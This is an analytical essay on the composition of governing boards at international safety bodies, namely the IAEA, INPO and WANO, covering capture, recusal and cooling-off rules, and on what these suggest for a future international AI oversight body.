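# Who sits on the boards of international safety bodies, and what this suggests for AI

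## What a safety board does and who can sit on it

International safety bodies write and supervise rules for technologies whose accidents can cross borders. Nuclear power, civil aviation and medicines each have at least one. In every such body, a fairly small group makes the final decisions. Some founders gave the seats in this group to governments, some to people from the industry, and some to individuals who are not allowed to have ties to either.

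Advanced AI has no body of this kind yet, though many people asked for one in autumn 2026. In September, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which urged UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. In October, 463 AI experts asked for an international body on containment, meaning the methods that keep a model inside the systems where its developer tests it, in a letter quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. At the end of November, the heads of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

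Almost none of them said who would be in charge. The leaders did not mention a board. The scientists said the founders should consult governments and a range of AI and cybersecurity experts, but being consulted would not give these people a vote. OpenAI left open what role governments could have, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, begins with a list of unsettled design questions. The list includes whether members should vote by consensus or by simple majority, but not who the members would be.

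### Board, panel and staff

One organisation's "council" may have the powers of another's "board", so it is easier to classify these groups by what they do than by their official names. The governing board makes an organisation's binding decisions. An expert panel is a group of specialists who assess evidence or draft rules but usually do not make the final decision. The permanent staff, often called the secretariat, do the daily work.

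Suppose an international AI agency requires companies to get permission before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, applies to release one.

The staff first review the application by checking the developer's documents and running their own tests. For example, they might give the model 200 tasks that involve breaking into copies of real computer networks and find that it succeeds at 31 with its safeguards switched on. They report this result to the board, which decides whether 31 is too many.

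The expert panel then interprets the number. It asks whether the 200 tasks resemble what a real attacker would try, whether the staff worked hard enough at getting around the safeguards, and how much the model adds to the tools that criminals can already buy. The panel still only gives advice, which might be that the model would substantially help a moderately skilled attacker and that identity checks on customers would remove most of the danger.

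The board votes on whether to permit the release, refuse it, or permit it on condition that the developer checks its customers' identities, and its members are accountable for the decision. They have to judge questions that no test can settle, such as how much risk is worth accepting for the model's benefits, or whether a refusal would push the developer into a country where the agency has no authority.

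AI already has expert panels in this sense. The panel behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it gave the report's chair only technical feedback. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific position on risks and opportunities, and a separate Advanced AI Governance Organization would set the standards. The paper says that even the commission would have to combat the politicization of its work.

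In practice the roles of the three groups also overlap. Staff who choose the tests have some control over what the panel can find. If a board has never gone against its panel, the panel is in effect making the decisions. And if the panel has already drafted a rule that the agency must refuse any model with a success rate above 10 percent, the invented application, at 15.5 percent, fails without the board deciding anything. A list of board members therefore shows only part of who has the power.

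### The kinds of member

A **state representative** speaks and votes on a government's instructions. The person may be a diplomat, a regulator or an engineer, but their instructions affect their vote more than their background does. Background still affects how well members can work together. In an IPS Journal opinion piece, a former OECD official argues that the Basel Committee, where national banking supervisors agree on common standards, works because its members hold roughly the same job at home. There is no equivalent job in AI. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the existing ones cannot investigate or sanction companies. One government might well send a telecoms regulator to an AI body and another a trade official.

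An **insider** is someone who works for or is paid by the industry the board oversees, or who was sent by its trade association. This includes a developer's head of safety and a professor who does paid consulting for the developer.

An **independent expert** is a specialist who serves in a personal capacity and has no disqualifying tie to the industry. Serving in a personal capacity means acting on one's own judgement and taking no instructions from a government or an employer. This alone does not make someone independent, though people often treat the two as the same. An engineer whose company lends her to the agency on full salary may take no instructions from anyone, but she is still an insider. A government can nominate an independent expert, provided it does not interfere afterwards.

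The last kind is a **representative of an affected group**, who speaks for people living with the consequences of the board's decisions. In medicine these are patients. For AI it is much less clear who they would be, because nearly everyone is affected in some way. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* would put the states most exposed to biological and cyber risk at the centre of setting standards for testing and reporting. A board could seat those states and still have no one from civil society. The *IPS Journal* piece complains that when the UN Security Council heard from AI company heads in September 2026, nobody from civil society spoke, and nobody from the Global South apart from the representatives of member countries.

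### Four questions to ask of any board

1. **Who chooses the members?** It may be governments, companies, an assembly of all the member countries, or the sitting members themselves. Whoever can reappoint a member has some hold on that person, even one who formally takes no instructions.
2. **Who is eligible?** Rules on nationality, profession or experience can narrow the field more than they seem to. If an AI agency required ten years' experience of building large models, nearly every candidate would be a current or former employee of a handful of companies.
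3. **What disqualifies a person?** A current job in the industry is the obvious bar. Shares, research grants, past jobs and a spouse's job are harder cases, and so is a post in government.
4. **What can the members decide?** They may be able to bind companies or states, or only to recommend. The voting rule belongs here too.

The voting rule can greatly change how much power a seat carries. Suppose five of a board's 15 members are insiders, and all five oppose a new safety rule. If the rule needs a simple majority of eight, the insiders need three allies to stop it. If it needs two thirds, which is ten votes, they need only one. If the board works by consensus, any one of them can stop it alone. The *IPS Journal* piece mentions that countries avoid this last problem when approving assessments under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention by using "consensus minus one", so that a single objector,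 such as the country under assessment, cannot block the result.

### Knowledge, independence and authority

The main argument for including insiders is their knowledge. The people who understand the newest models best tend to work for the companies that build them, and those companies also tend to have the computers needed to test the models at scale. In a passage quoted in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that industry should pay for most of a proposed American testing organisation because it would need world-class technical staff and a great deal of computing power. Insiders can also help to secure compliance, because they know which rules a company can meet and because a company will find it awkward to denounce a rule that its own engineers helped to write.

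Insiders may also write rules that suit their employers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez competes with those labs, so he has an interest in the matter, but his concern is plausible. A compulsory test that costs $50 million would be a minor expense for the largest developers but could put a small one out of business. Insiders could sincerely support such a test on safety grounds and still profit from it.

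When independent experts call a model safe, the public has more reason to believe them than the company that built it. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight. But outsiders have difficulty getting access to models, and this is true even of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. In October 2026, CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that the Trump administration had just lifted a block on American labs giving the institute early access to their models. Outsiders' knowledge also goes out of date quickly in this field, and an academic who last worked inside a developer three years ago may be relying on knowledge of a kind of system that no longer exists.

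Unlike insiders or independent experts, a government can make a company obey. It can pass a law that forces a developer to hand over a model for testing, or send inspectors into a data centre. Legitimacy is another argument for giving governments a role, and some developers accept it. Altman told the Security Council that governments "accountable to the people they serve" must help to shape the most important decisions, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

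But state representatives bring their governments' interests with them. In the same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China in AI and would stay there, and that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, insisted that every country should be able to choose AI technology as it sees fit, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). An American or Chinese representative on an AI board would presumably arrive with similar instructions, whatever the staff's tests had found. Leaving the two countries out would avoid the quarrel but leave the board with little authority over the companies that matter most. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories of the leaders' call in September, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight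 of frontier AI models* (2026).

Founders can try to get more than one of these benefits by mixing kinds of member on a single board, or by putting governments on the board and experts on a separate panel. The *IPS Journal* piece favours something like the second arrangement, with an independent technical body inside an institution of states. A simpler option is to let insiders attend and answer questions without a vote. The board then gets much of their knowledge, though perhaps less of their companies' goodwill.

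### Capture, and the rules meant to prevent it

**Regulatory capture** occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and it can happen without bribery. Ten years on, the invented AI agency might still use tests that the developers wrote, because writing new ones takes access that only the developers can give. Half of its staff might have come from those companies and hope to go back. The board might ask the same few firms to comment on every draft rule, rarely hear from anyone else, and approve nearly every release. The approval rate alone would not prove capture, since developers might be withdrawing their weak applications before the vote. Stronger evidence would be that the board kept accepting the developers' account when the agency's own tests contradicted it.

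A **conflict of interest** is a tie, usually financial, that could bias a member's judgement, though a person can have one and still judge fairly. The paper by Ho and colleagues is a mild example from research. It discusses how international institutions might govern AI companies, and of its eleven authors, three worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI and another was a contractor for OpenAI. The affiliations are on the first page, so readers can allow for them and judge the arguments on their merits. Disclosure helps less on a board, because a biased vote still counts in full when everyone knows about the bias.

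Boards therefore use **recusal**, a member's withdrawal from a particular discussion or vote because of a conflict of interest. If a board member owns shares in the developer that wants to release its model, she leaves the room and the other 14 decide. An employee of a rival developer should probably leave too, since his company gains from every month of delay. Recusal works tolerably well for decisions about one company but badly for general rules. All five insiders have a stake in a vote on whether to raise the capability threshold for the whole industry, and there is little point in seating them if they all withdraw.

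A **cooling-off period** is the time that must pass between working for the industry and serving on the body, or the reverse. With a two-year period, a researcher who leaves a frontier developer in January 2027 could join the board in January 2029. A period after board service addresses the temptation to go easy on a company in the hope of a job there. Long periods have drawbacks in AI, because a researcher's knowledge becomes dated during the wait and some good candidates will not wait. Waiting also doesn't remove the financial interest of a member who keeps shares in a former employer, so a body that cares about this needs a separate rule requiring members to sell them.

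## The International Atomic Energy Agency: governments on the board, experts as advisers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons, which is known as safeguards work. It also writes safety standards for reactors and helps poorer countries use nuclear technology. Its roughly 180 member states meet once a year in a General Conference, but a Board of Governors makes most of the binding decisions, and governments hold all 35 of its seats. Anyone who proposes an "IAEA for AI" has to decide whether to copy this board structure.

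### How a state gets a seat

Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, fills the Board's seats in two ways. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing raw materials such as uranium. The Statute divides the world into eight regions, and the Board also designates the most advanced state in any region that has none of the ten. Three regions currently have none, so there are 13 designated seats.

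The General Conference elects the other 22 members. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and South East Asia and the Far East one each. The other two seats move between regions. Elected states serve for two years and then have to step down for at least one term. In September 2025, the Conference elected eleven states, including Belgium, Niger and the Philippines (IAEA, 2025). Designated states serve for one year, but the Board can designate them again every year. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the negotiations over the Board (Mayhew, 2026), the American delegation admitted in 1969 that there were "11 de facto permanent members".

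A state must belong to a regional group to stand for election to the board. The groups, not the agency's staff, decide whom to admit, and they need not give reasons. Kazakhstan, a major uranium producer, tried for about 30 years to join one. In 2025 it threatened to run against the Philippines for the Far East's seat, and the Far East group then admitted it. Mayhew found that twelve member states still belong to no group and so cannot stand.

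Article VI sets no requirements for the person who fills a seat. Each government sends whom it likes, now often its ambassador in Vienna, and the governor votes as the government instructs. Fischer writes in *History of the IAEA* that within a few years of 1963 most governors were the heads of their countries' nuclear energy commissions. They knew one another as fellow scientists, and they finished the Board's business in two meetings a year of two or three days each. This supports the point about the Basel Committee, that members work together well when they hold similar jobs at home. But several of these commissions built reactors as well as regulating them, so their heads were insiders in the ordinary sense as well as state representatives.

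### Votes and powers

Each member of the Board has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, but decisions on the size of the budget need a two-thirds majority. Two thirds of the members, or 24 states, must be present for the Board to meet.

The Statute has no rule on recusal. A state can vote on a report about its own conduct, or that of an ally or enemy. It loses its vote automatically only if it owes the agency at least two years' contributions. The General Conference can also suspend a state that has persistently broken the rules, by a two-thirds majority, if the Board recommends it.

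The Board appoints the Director General, with the Conference's approval, to run the staff. It also draws up the budget and supervises the agency's programmes. Its authority over safety is fairly weak, because the agency's standards bind only its own operations and the projects it assists, unless a state asks for more. The Board has real power over states through safeguards, especially since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

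Under Article XII, inspectors who find a violation report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a state has broken its obligations (a finding of non-compliance), it calls on the state to put things right and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment. It cannot fine anyone or shut down a plant. For a state that needs no help from the agency, only the report to the Security Council could really hurt, since the Council can impose sanctions.

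### South Africa loses its seat

The Board once tried to apply the words "most advanced" as a technical test. In 1962 Argentina challenged Brazil's designation as the leading nuclear state in Latin America, and the Board asked three experts to weigh the evidence. They found too little basis for ranking either country first. Fischer reports that the two governments had by then agreed to take turns.

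South Africa had held a designated seat since 1957. It produced uranium, and no other African state had a comparable nuclear programme. For years, the way the regions were drawn also helped it keep the seat. Africa and the Middle East formed one region, where the only credible alternative was Israel, which the Arab members would never have accepted. An amendment that took effect in 1973 moved the Middle East into a region with South Asia. South Africa had seen that this would threaten its seat and opposed the amendment, but failed to stop it.

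In September 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to reconsider South Africa's designation as a member. The resolution, the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), called South Africa's government unfit to represent Africa because of apartheid and because it did not cooperate with the rest of the continent on nuclear energy. The resolution did not dispute that South Africa was the most advanced African country in nuclear technology. According to the IAEA's record of the meeting, one delegate objected that the agency was lending respectability to apartheid by treating South Africa as a permanent member.

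The following June the Board gave the seat to Egypt by 19 votes to 13, with one abstention. Egypt had a very modest nuclear programme and produced no uranium, so Fischer calls the decision "patently political". This seems right, though the majority had few other options. The Statute contained no ground for refusing a designated seat to a government that most members found intolerable, so they had to declare Egypt more advanced. South Africa got the seat back in 1995, after apartheid had ended and with Egypt's agreement. In 2016 its ambassador became chair of the Board (SAnews, *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors*, 2016).

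Russia's position shows how much this kind of pressure depends on the target. In June 2026 the European Union (2026) told the Board that it was unacceptable for a designated member to go on violating the territorial integrity of another member state. In the same statement it took note of the new designations and acknowledged that they followed Article VI. South Africa held a regional seat, so its opponents needed only one plausible rival. Russia's opponents would have to name ten states more advanced in nuclear technology, which nobody could credibly do.

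### The votes on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance after a long investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran then refused to let inspectors into the bombed plants. A year later the agency could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was or how much was left. It had earlier estimated that the stock included about 440 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*.

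In June 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany brought the Board a resolution demanding information and access. It passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks* (2026). Western officials had discussed adding a referral to the Security Council but left it out.

On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, its first such report on the country in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Another state could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to 24 Chasa.

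The vote was not close under the simple-majority rule, but the sponsors would have fallen one vote short of the 24 they needed if the Statute had required two thirds of all 35 members. Article XII states that the Board "shall report" non-compliance, which sounds like a duty, but the governments on the Board evidently treated the timing as their choice, since nearly 15 months passed between the finding and the report.

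Nobody disputed the inspectors' central point, that they could not get into the sites. Iran's ambassador told the Board that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". The governors disagreed about what to do, and their own interests plainly showed in that argument. The United States helped write a resolution about access to plants it had bombed, and voted on it. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

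The two countries can also veto any action by the Security Council. This makes action unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The Board had the same authority in both years, but the big powers agreed with one another more in 2006.

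### Where the experts sit

The agency has always had outside experts, but as advisers. The first important group, the Scientific Advisory Committee, began work in the late 1950s. Its members were the people Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, had picked to oversee two scientific conferences in Geneva. They included Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the American atomic bomb, and W. B. Lewis, who had helped to develop Canada's CANDU reactor. Three members also sat and voted on the board they advised. A rule against ties to governments or reactor builders would have excluded much of the committee, though there may have been few nuclear scientists without such ties in 1958. The committee reviewed the agency's scientific programme every year until 1988, when more specialised groups replaced it.

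One of the agency's expert advisory groups is the International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), which dates from 1985 and gives non-binding advice on the principles of reactor safety. The Director General appoints its members, who serve in a personal capacity and come from regulators, research institutes, universities and the nuclear industry. INSAG's report on the 1986 Chernobyl accident relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna that summer, and it put most of the blame on the plant's operators. In 1992, with better information, INSAG published a revised account that gave much more weight to faults in the reactor's design. The members' independence had not helped much in 1986 because the Soviet state, which owned the reactor, also controlled the evidence.

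The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, or SAGSI, has advised the Director General since 1975 on how to inspect. It has considered, for instance, how much missing plutonium inspectors should be able to detect, and how quickly. Here too the Director General appoints the members, who serve in a personal capacity. Most have come from national safeguards authorities and government laboratories, and few from companies that run plants. They are formally free of instructions, but many return afterwards to government employers that have their own views on the questions SAGSI considers.

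A Commission on Safety Standards, set up in the mid-1990s, handles the safety standards. The Director General appoints this group too, but chooses senior officials who are responsible for such standards in their own countries. Because they are chosen for their government posts, they are closer to state representatives than to independent experts. Employees of nuclear companies do not qualify, although industry associations can send observers to the committees that review the drafts. The most important standards then go to the Board for approval.

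None of these groups can overrule a government, but their advice has some influence on governments, and Directors General have used it to persuade them. Fischer writes that most of the technical committees nominally advised the Director General, who picked their members to get recommendations that would sway the member states. He usually consulted the states concerned before appointing their experts. A government is probably more willing to listen to a panel that includes someone it knows.

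Inspectors have the strongest formal protection of anyone in the agency. They are employees appointed by the Director General, and Article VII of the Statute forbids all staff to seek or receive instructions from outside. Member states promise not to try to influence them. A person on a company's payroll could hardly meet this standard, though the article does not mention past or future jobs in the industry. Inspectors have a right of access "at all times to all places and data" they need for their work, but the agency must consult a state before assigning particular inspectors to it.

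States have a poor record of keeping their promise not to interfere. Under the Statute, the Director General makes appointments, but according to Fischer, governments pressed him about nothing more persistently. They wanted posts for their own citizens, and the Board insisted on being consulted about every senior appointment. The inspectors also work within limits that governments have set. Until the early 1990s, inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared, and they missed the undeclared plants that Iraq had been running for years.

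The inspectors described so far answer to governments. The companies that run nuclear plants also inspect one another through their own organisations.

### Seats for the most advanced states

Critics have complained since before the agency opened that the states with the most to inspect have the most secure seats on the board that oversees inspections. In the negotiations of 1955 and 1956, Burma warned of a "monopoly" and India of "a colonial situation". Egypt asked that countries claiming to be advanced at least be required to prove it.

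The first Board gave them some reason for suspicion. Twelve states had drafted the Statute, and the same twelve, with six others, sat on the commission that made the first designations. Eleven of the twelve received designated seats, and the other two of the 13 designated seats went to Japan and Sweden. Mayhew records that Iran has argued since 2015 that the result is a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership", and that the United States and Britain have defended the arrangement. Iran has its own quarrel with the Board, but its description of Article VI is fairly accurate, since the outgoing members choose 13 members of the next Board and can choose themselves.

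Some governments have even cited inspection as a reason to have a seat. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was about to take effect, West Germany and Italy expected that they, Japan and Canada would undergo most of the inspections. They argued that this entitled them to permanent places on the Board, and the amendment of 1973 made room for them. Frequent inspections would be unlikely to get a drug company a vote at its regulator, but a state has a better case because it must consent to being inspected.

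The complaint that board members oversee themselves does not quite fit the nuclear-weapon states, because the agency inspects them very little. The United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants to inspection, but the agency has only ever had the money to select a few. These states help to enforce obligations that do not apply to them, which may be worse than overseeing themselves, at least in the eyes of the countries under inspection.

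The numbers weaken the complaint somewhat. The designated states hold 13 of the 35 votes, which is not a majority, and they often disagree, as they did over Iran. Together they could block a budget, which needs two thirds, but they could not pass anything without votes from other states. The Soviet Union and its allies used this kind of blocking power in 1981, when they stopped two candidates for Director General from reaching a two-thirds majority.

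The usual reply to this complaint is that the advanced states would not have joined on other terms. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, told the negotiators that without the producers "there would be no Agency". There is some evidence for this in the Statute, which could take effect only after 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Those five then took the first five seats for the most advanced states. Some critics also accepted the bargain. The Philippines proposed replacing three of the designated seats with elected ones, but dropped the idea to avoid endangering the agency's creation.

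Member states can also still threaten to leave. A state that dislikes an amendment to the Statute may withdraw. In 1982, the American and British delegations walked out when the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. Both houses of the US Congress had already called for withholding money from any UN body that did this.

The reply is plausible, but the agency's need for the nuclear powers as members does not show that they needed seats with no time limit, or that they should help choose their own successors. The seats did little to make them loyal to the agency in its early years. The United States bypassed the agency it had proposed by making many bilateral nuclear agreements, and the Soviet Union spent the early 1960s attacking safeguards. It changed its mind in 1963, and Fischer dates the agency's rise from then. At best, the seats may have kept both countries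 involved until they wanted the same thing.

The arrangement has also proved very hard to change. A working group in 1988 tried six formulas for sharing out the seats, including population, nuclear capacity and financial contributions, and concluded that none was adequate on its own. In the 1990s another group found fairly wide support for a list of criteria for being "most advanced" but could not agree on how to weigh them. The General Conference approved an amendment in 1999 that would enlarge the Board to 43 members. For it to take effect, two thirds of member states must accept it, and 90 percent of those voting must approve a list that assigns every state to a region. The Board has not yet adopted such a list. Mayhew reports that by 2025, 68 of the required 120 states had accepted the amendment. Fewer than two a year have been accepting it, and at that rate reaching 120 would take at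 least another 25 years.

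## Nuclear operators that inspect one another: INPO and WANO

Nuclear operators control and pay for two organisations that inspect their plants, and industry insiders fill the governing boards of both. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in Atlanta, includes every nuclear utility in the United States. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with its head office in London, includes every company in the world that runs a commercial nuclear plant.

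### How they began

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Within about two months, many utility executives decided they needed a way to help one another with safety. An INPO representative recalled this at an early meeting with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and admitted that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". That autumn the Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, asked for stricter federal rules but also urged the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded INPO in December.

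WANO followed in May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. According to a WANO presentation, operators had realised that an event at one plant would affect every plant. The IAEA also reviews plants, but only when a government invites it.

### Boards of chief executives

INPO's members elect its board every year. In 2007 the board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to a description that INPO wrote for the NRC. At least two directors must have recent experience directly supervising a nuclear plant. In practice, directors must work in the industry, which would disqualify a candidate at many other safety bodies.

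The board elects INPO's president, who also sits on the board. It approves members' dues, which provide most of INPO's annual budget of about $110 million. These details come from INPO's January 2025 account of itself, which the NRC included in a report on American nuclear safety. Because utility executives fill the board, the industry added an advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside nuclear power, such as scientists, educators and finance experts. They review INPO's work from time to time but have no vote.

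Outsiders have more power over training. Federal rules require utilities to train their plant staff, and the NRC relies on INPO's accreditation system to show that they do. A separate board decides on accreditation in panels of five, three of whom must come from outside the nuclear utilities, according to an interview with an INPO executive, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). The NRC nominates some of the members. Utility employees are therefore a minority on the panels that handle the only part of INPO's work directly tied to federal regulation.

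WANO's board has 15 seats. Each of its four regional centres, in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, has three: one for the chair of the regional board, one for the chief executive of the region's largest member, and one for a person the regional board nominates. WANO's chair, president and chief executive hold the other three, according to WANO's *Governance and structure*, which mentions no outside advisers. The automatic seat for each region's largest member resembles the IAEA's seats for the most advanced states, though size is much easier to measure than how advanced a state is.

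Some of WANO's governors run state-owned companies, such as Rosenergoatom in Russia, so their governments may well influence them too. Place told Gallier that several utilities had moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris one because of the war in Ukraine.

### A plant review

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, and in 2011 it described INPO's reviews. Each plant had a full review about every two years, typically by a team of 20. About a third of the team were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. Nobody in this last group could work for the company under review.

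The INPO team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and then two weeks on site. It watched the operators handle exercises in a simulator and, where possible, start up or shut down the reactor. INPO discouraged its inspectors from relying on checklists, and they paid as much attention to how people worked as to the equipment. They took another week to write their report and perhaps one more to review it with INPO's president.

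INPO kept its report on each plant confidential. The plant had to reply with a plan for fixing each problem, and INPO passed useful lessons to other plants without naming the site. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if they trust the inspectors to keep the information private. But this secrecy also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out how its peers rate it. INPO makes sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules, but first gives the utility a chance to report it.

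INPO also graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010 about 40 percent of plants had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or a 4. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a conference each year, usually in November, INPO's president took the utilities' chief executives, then 26 people, into a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

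Bad grades also cost utilities money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual company that insures American plants against damage, charges less for plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had tried. At that time the insurer could read the grades at INPO's office but could not have copies. It now receives the evaluation reports.

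If a utility still does not respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board of directors. The last step is to suspend the utility's membership.

INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry figures that INPO had convened then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO and its panel were evidently willing to be harsh, but more than two years passed between INPO's first warnings and the shutdown, and the order came from the public regulator.

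### Why insiders might be strict

Joseph Rees offered an explanation for this harshness in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on more than a hundred interviews. He found that utilities had kept to themselves before the Three Mile Island accident. They learned from the accident that the public and the government would judge all of them by the worst one, so any unsafe utility threatened the others. Rees called the result communitarian regulation, in which a group holds its own members to shared standards.

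To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose that skimping on maintenance saves one utility $20 million a year and raises its yearly risk of a meltdown by one in a thousand. A meltdown would cost that utility $10 billion and the other utilities a combined $40 billion, through forced shutdowns, new rules and cancelled projects. Skimping therefore adds $10 million a year to the careless utility's expected losses, which is less than it saves. It adds $40 million a year to the others' expected losses and saves them nothing, so they have a good reason to pay for inspectors and to listen to them.

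Experience supports Rees's premise that an accident at one plant hurts the whole industry. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry did not expand for three decades. The Fukushima accident in Japan led Germany to close all its reactors (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

However, the sums above leave out what the plant's neighbours would lose, and executives have no special reason to count it. Executives have a motive to correct a company that lags on safety, but much less motive to adopt an expensive precaution that every company would have to pay for, especially against a danger they all consider remote. They also share an interest in keeping bad news private.

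### Evidence on performance

American reactors run better than they did in the 1980s. Then, a typical reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum output over a year and shut down automatically about seven times. By 2010 it produced about 91 percent, the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (World Nuclear News, 2010) reports these figures, which James Ellis, then INPO's president, gave to the oil spill inquiry. For 2024, INPO reported a median of more than 93 percent for a similar measure of output.

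It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, the companies gained experience, and competition in some electricity markets gave them another reason to avoid shutdowns. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is some support, but such a model depends on assumptions about what the utilities would have done without INPO. Shutdowns and output are also only a rough guide to the risk of a rare disaster.

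The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO had made today's high levels of safety possible and that its reviews were "way more intrusive" than the NRC's own. Nieh is well placed to compare the two, but he is not disinterested, because he has also cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason for the NRC to inspect less. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants sceptically enough, and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

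Outsiders cannot easily settle such disputes, because INPO's results are confidential. One of its current goals is to halve the number of "consequential events", which can be forerunners of more serious ones. In January 2025 INPO wrote that this was proving challenging. A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements may be true, but the public cannot check them without the plants' data.

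### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), belonged to WANO, as every operator does. It also had an obvious interest in avoiding the disaster, which nearly bankrupted it.

The Japanese parliament appointed ten people to investigate the Fukushima accident. They included a seismologist, two doctors, two lawyers, a journalist and, to represent an affected group, the head of a business association from Okuma, one of the towns where the plant stands. None of them came from a nuclear operator. Their chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012).

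The commission concluded that the relationship between TEPCO and the government's nuclear safety agency amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The bureaucracy that promoted nuclear power also regulated it. Operators habitually resisted the regulators and covered up small accidents. TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power to the plant, but the regulators did not make the company prepare for one.

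Kurokawa also wrote that the Japanese industry had avoided absorbing the lessons of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. WANO existed to spread those lessons, but its reviewers had focused more on how well people ran their plants than on whether a plant could survive an event its designers had not planned for. Peer pressure works best on a company that falls below the others' standards. It did little when the operators and their regulator had underrated the same danger.

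In October 2011 WANO's members agreed to extend the reviews to emergency preparedness and the handling of severe accidents, to review every plant at least once every four years, and to review operators' head offices. More recently, INPO has helped WANO introduce continuous monitoring of plants' performance data, so that reviewers do not depend only on occasional visits. These reforms made the inspections broader and more frequent but left executives from the operators in charge. WANO's current president is Tomoaki Kobayakawa, who became head of TEPCO in 2017.

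### Japan's rules for commissioners

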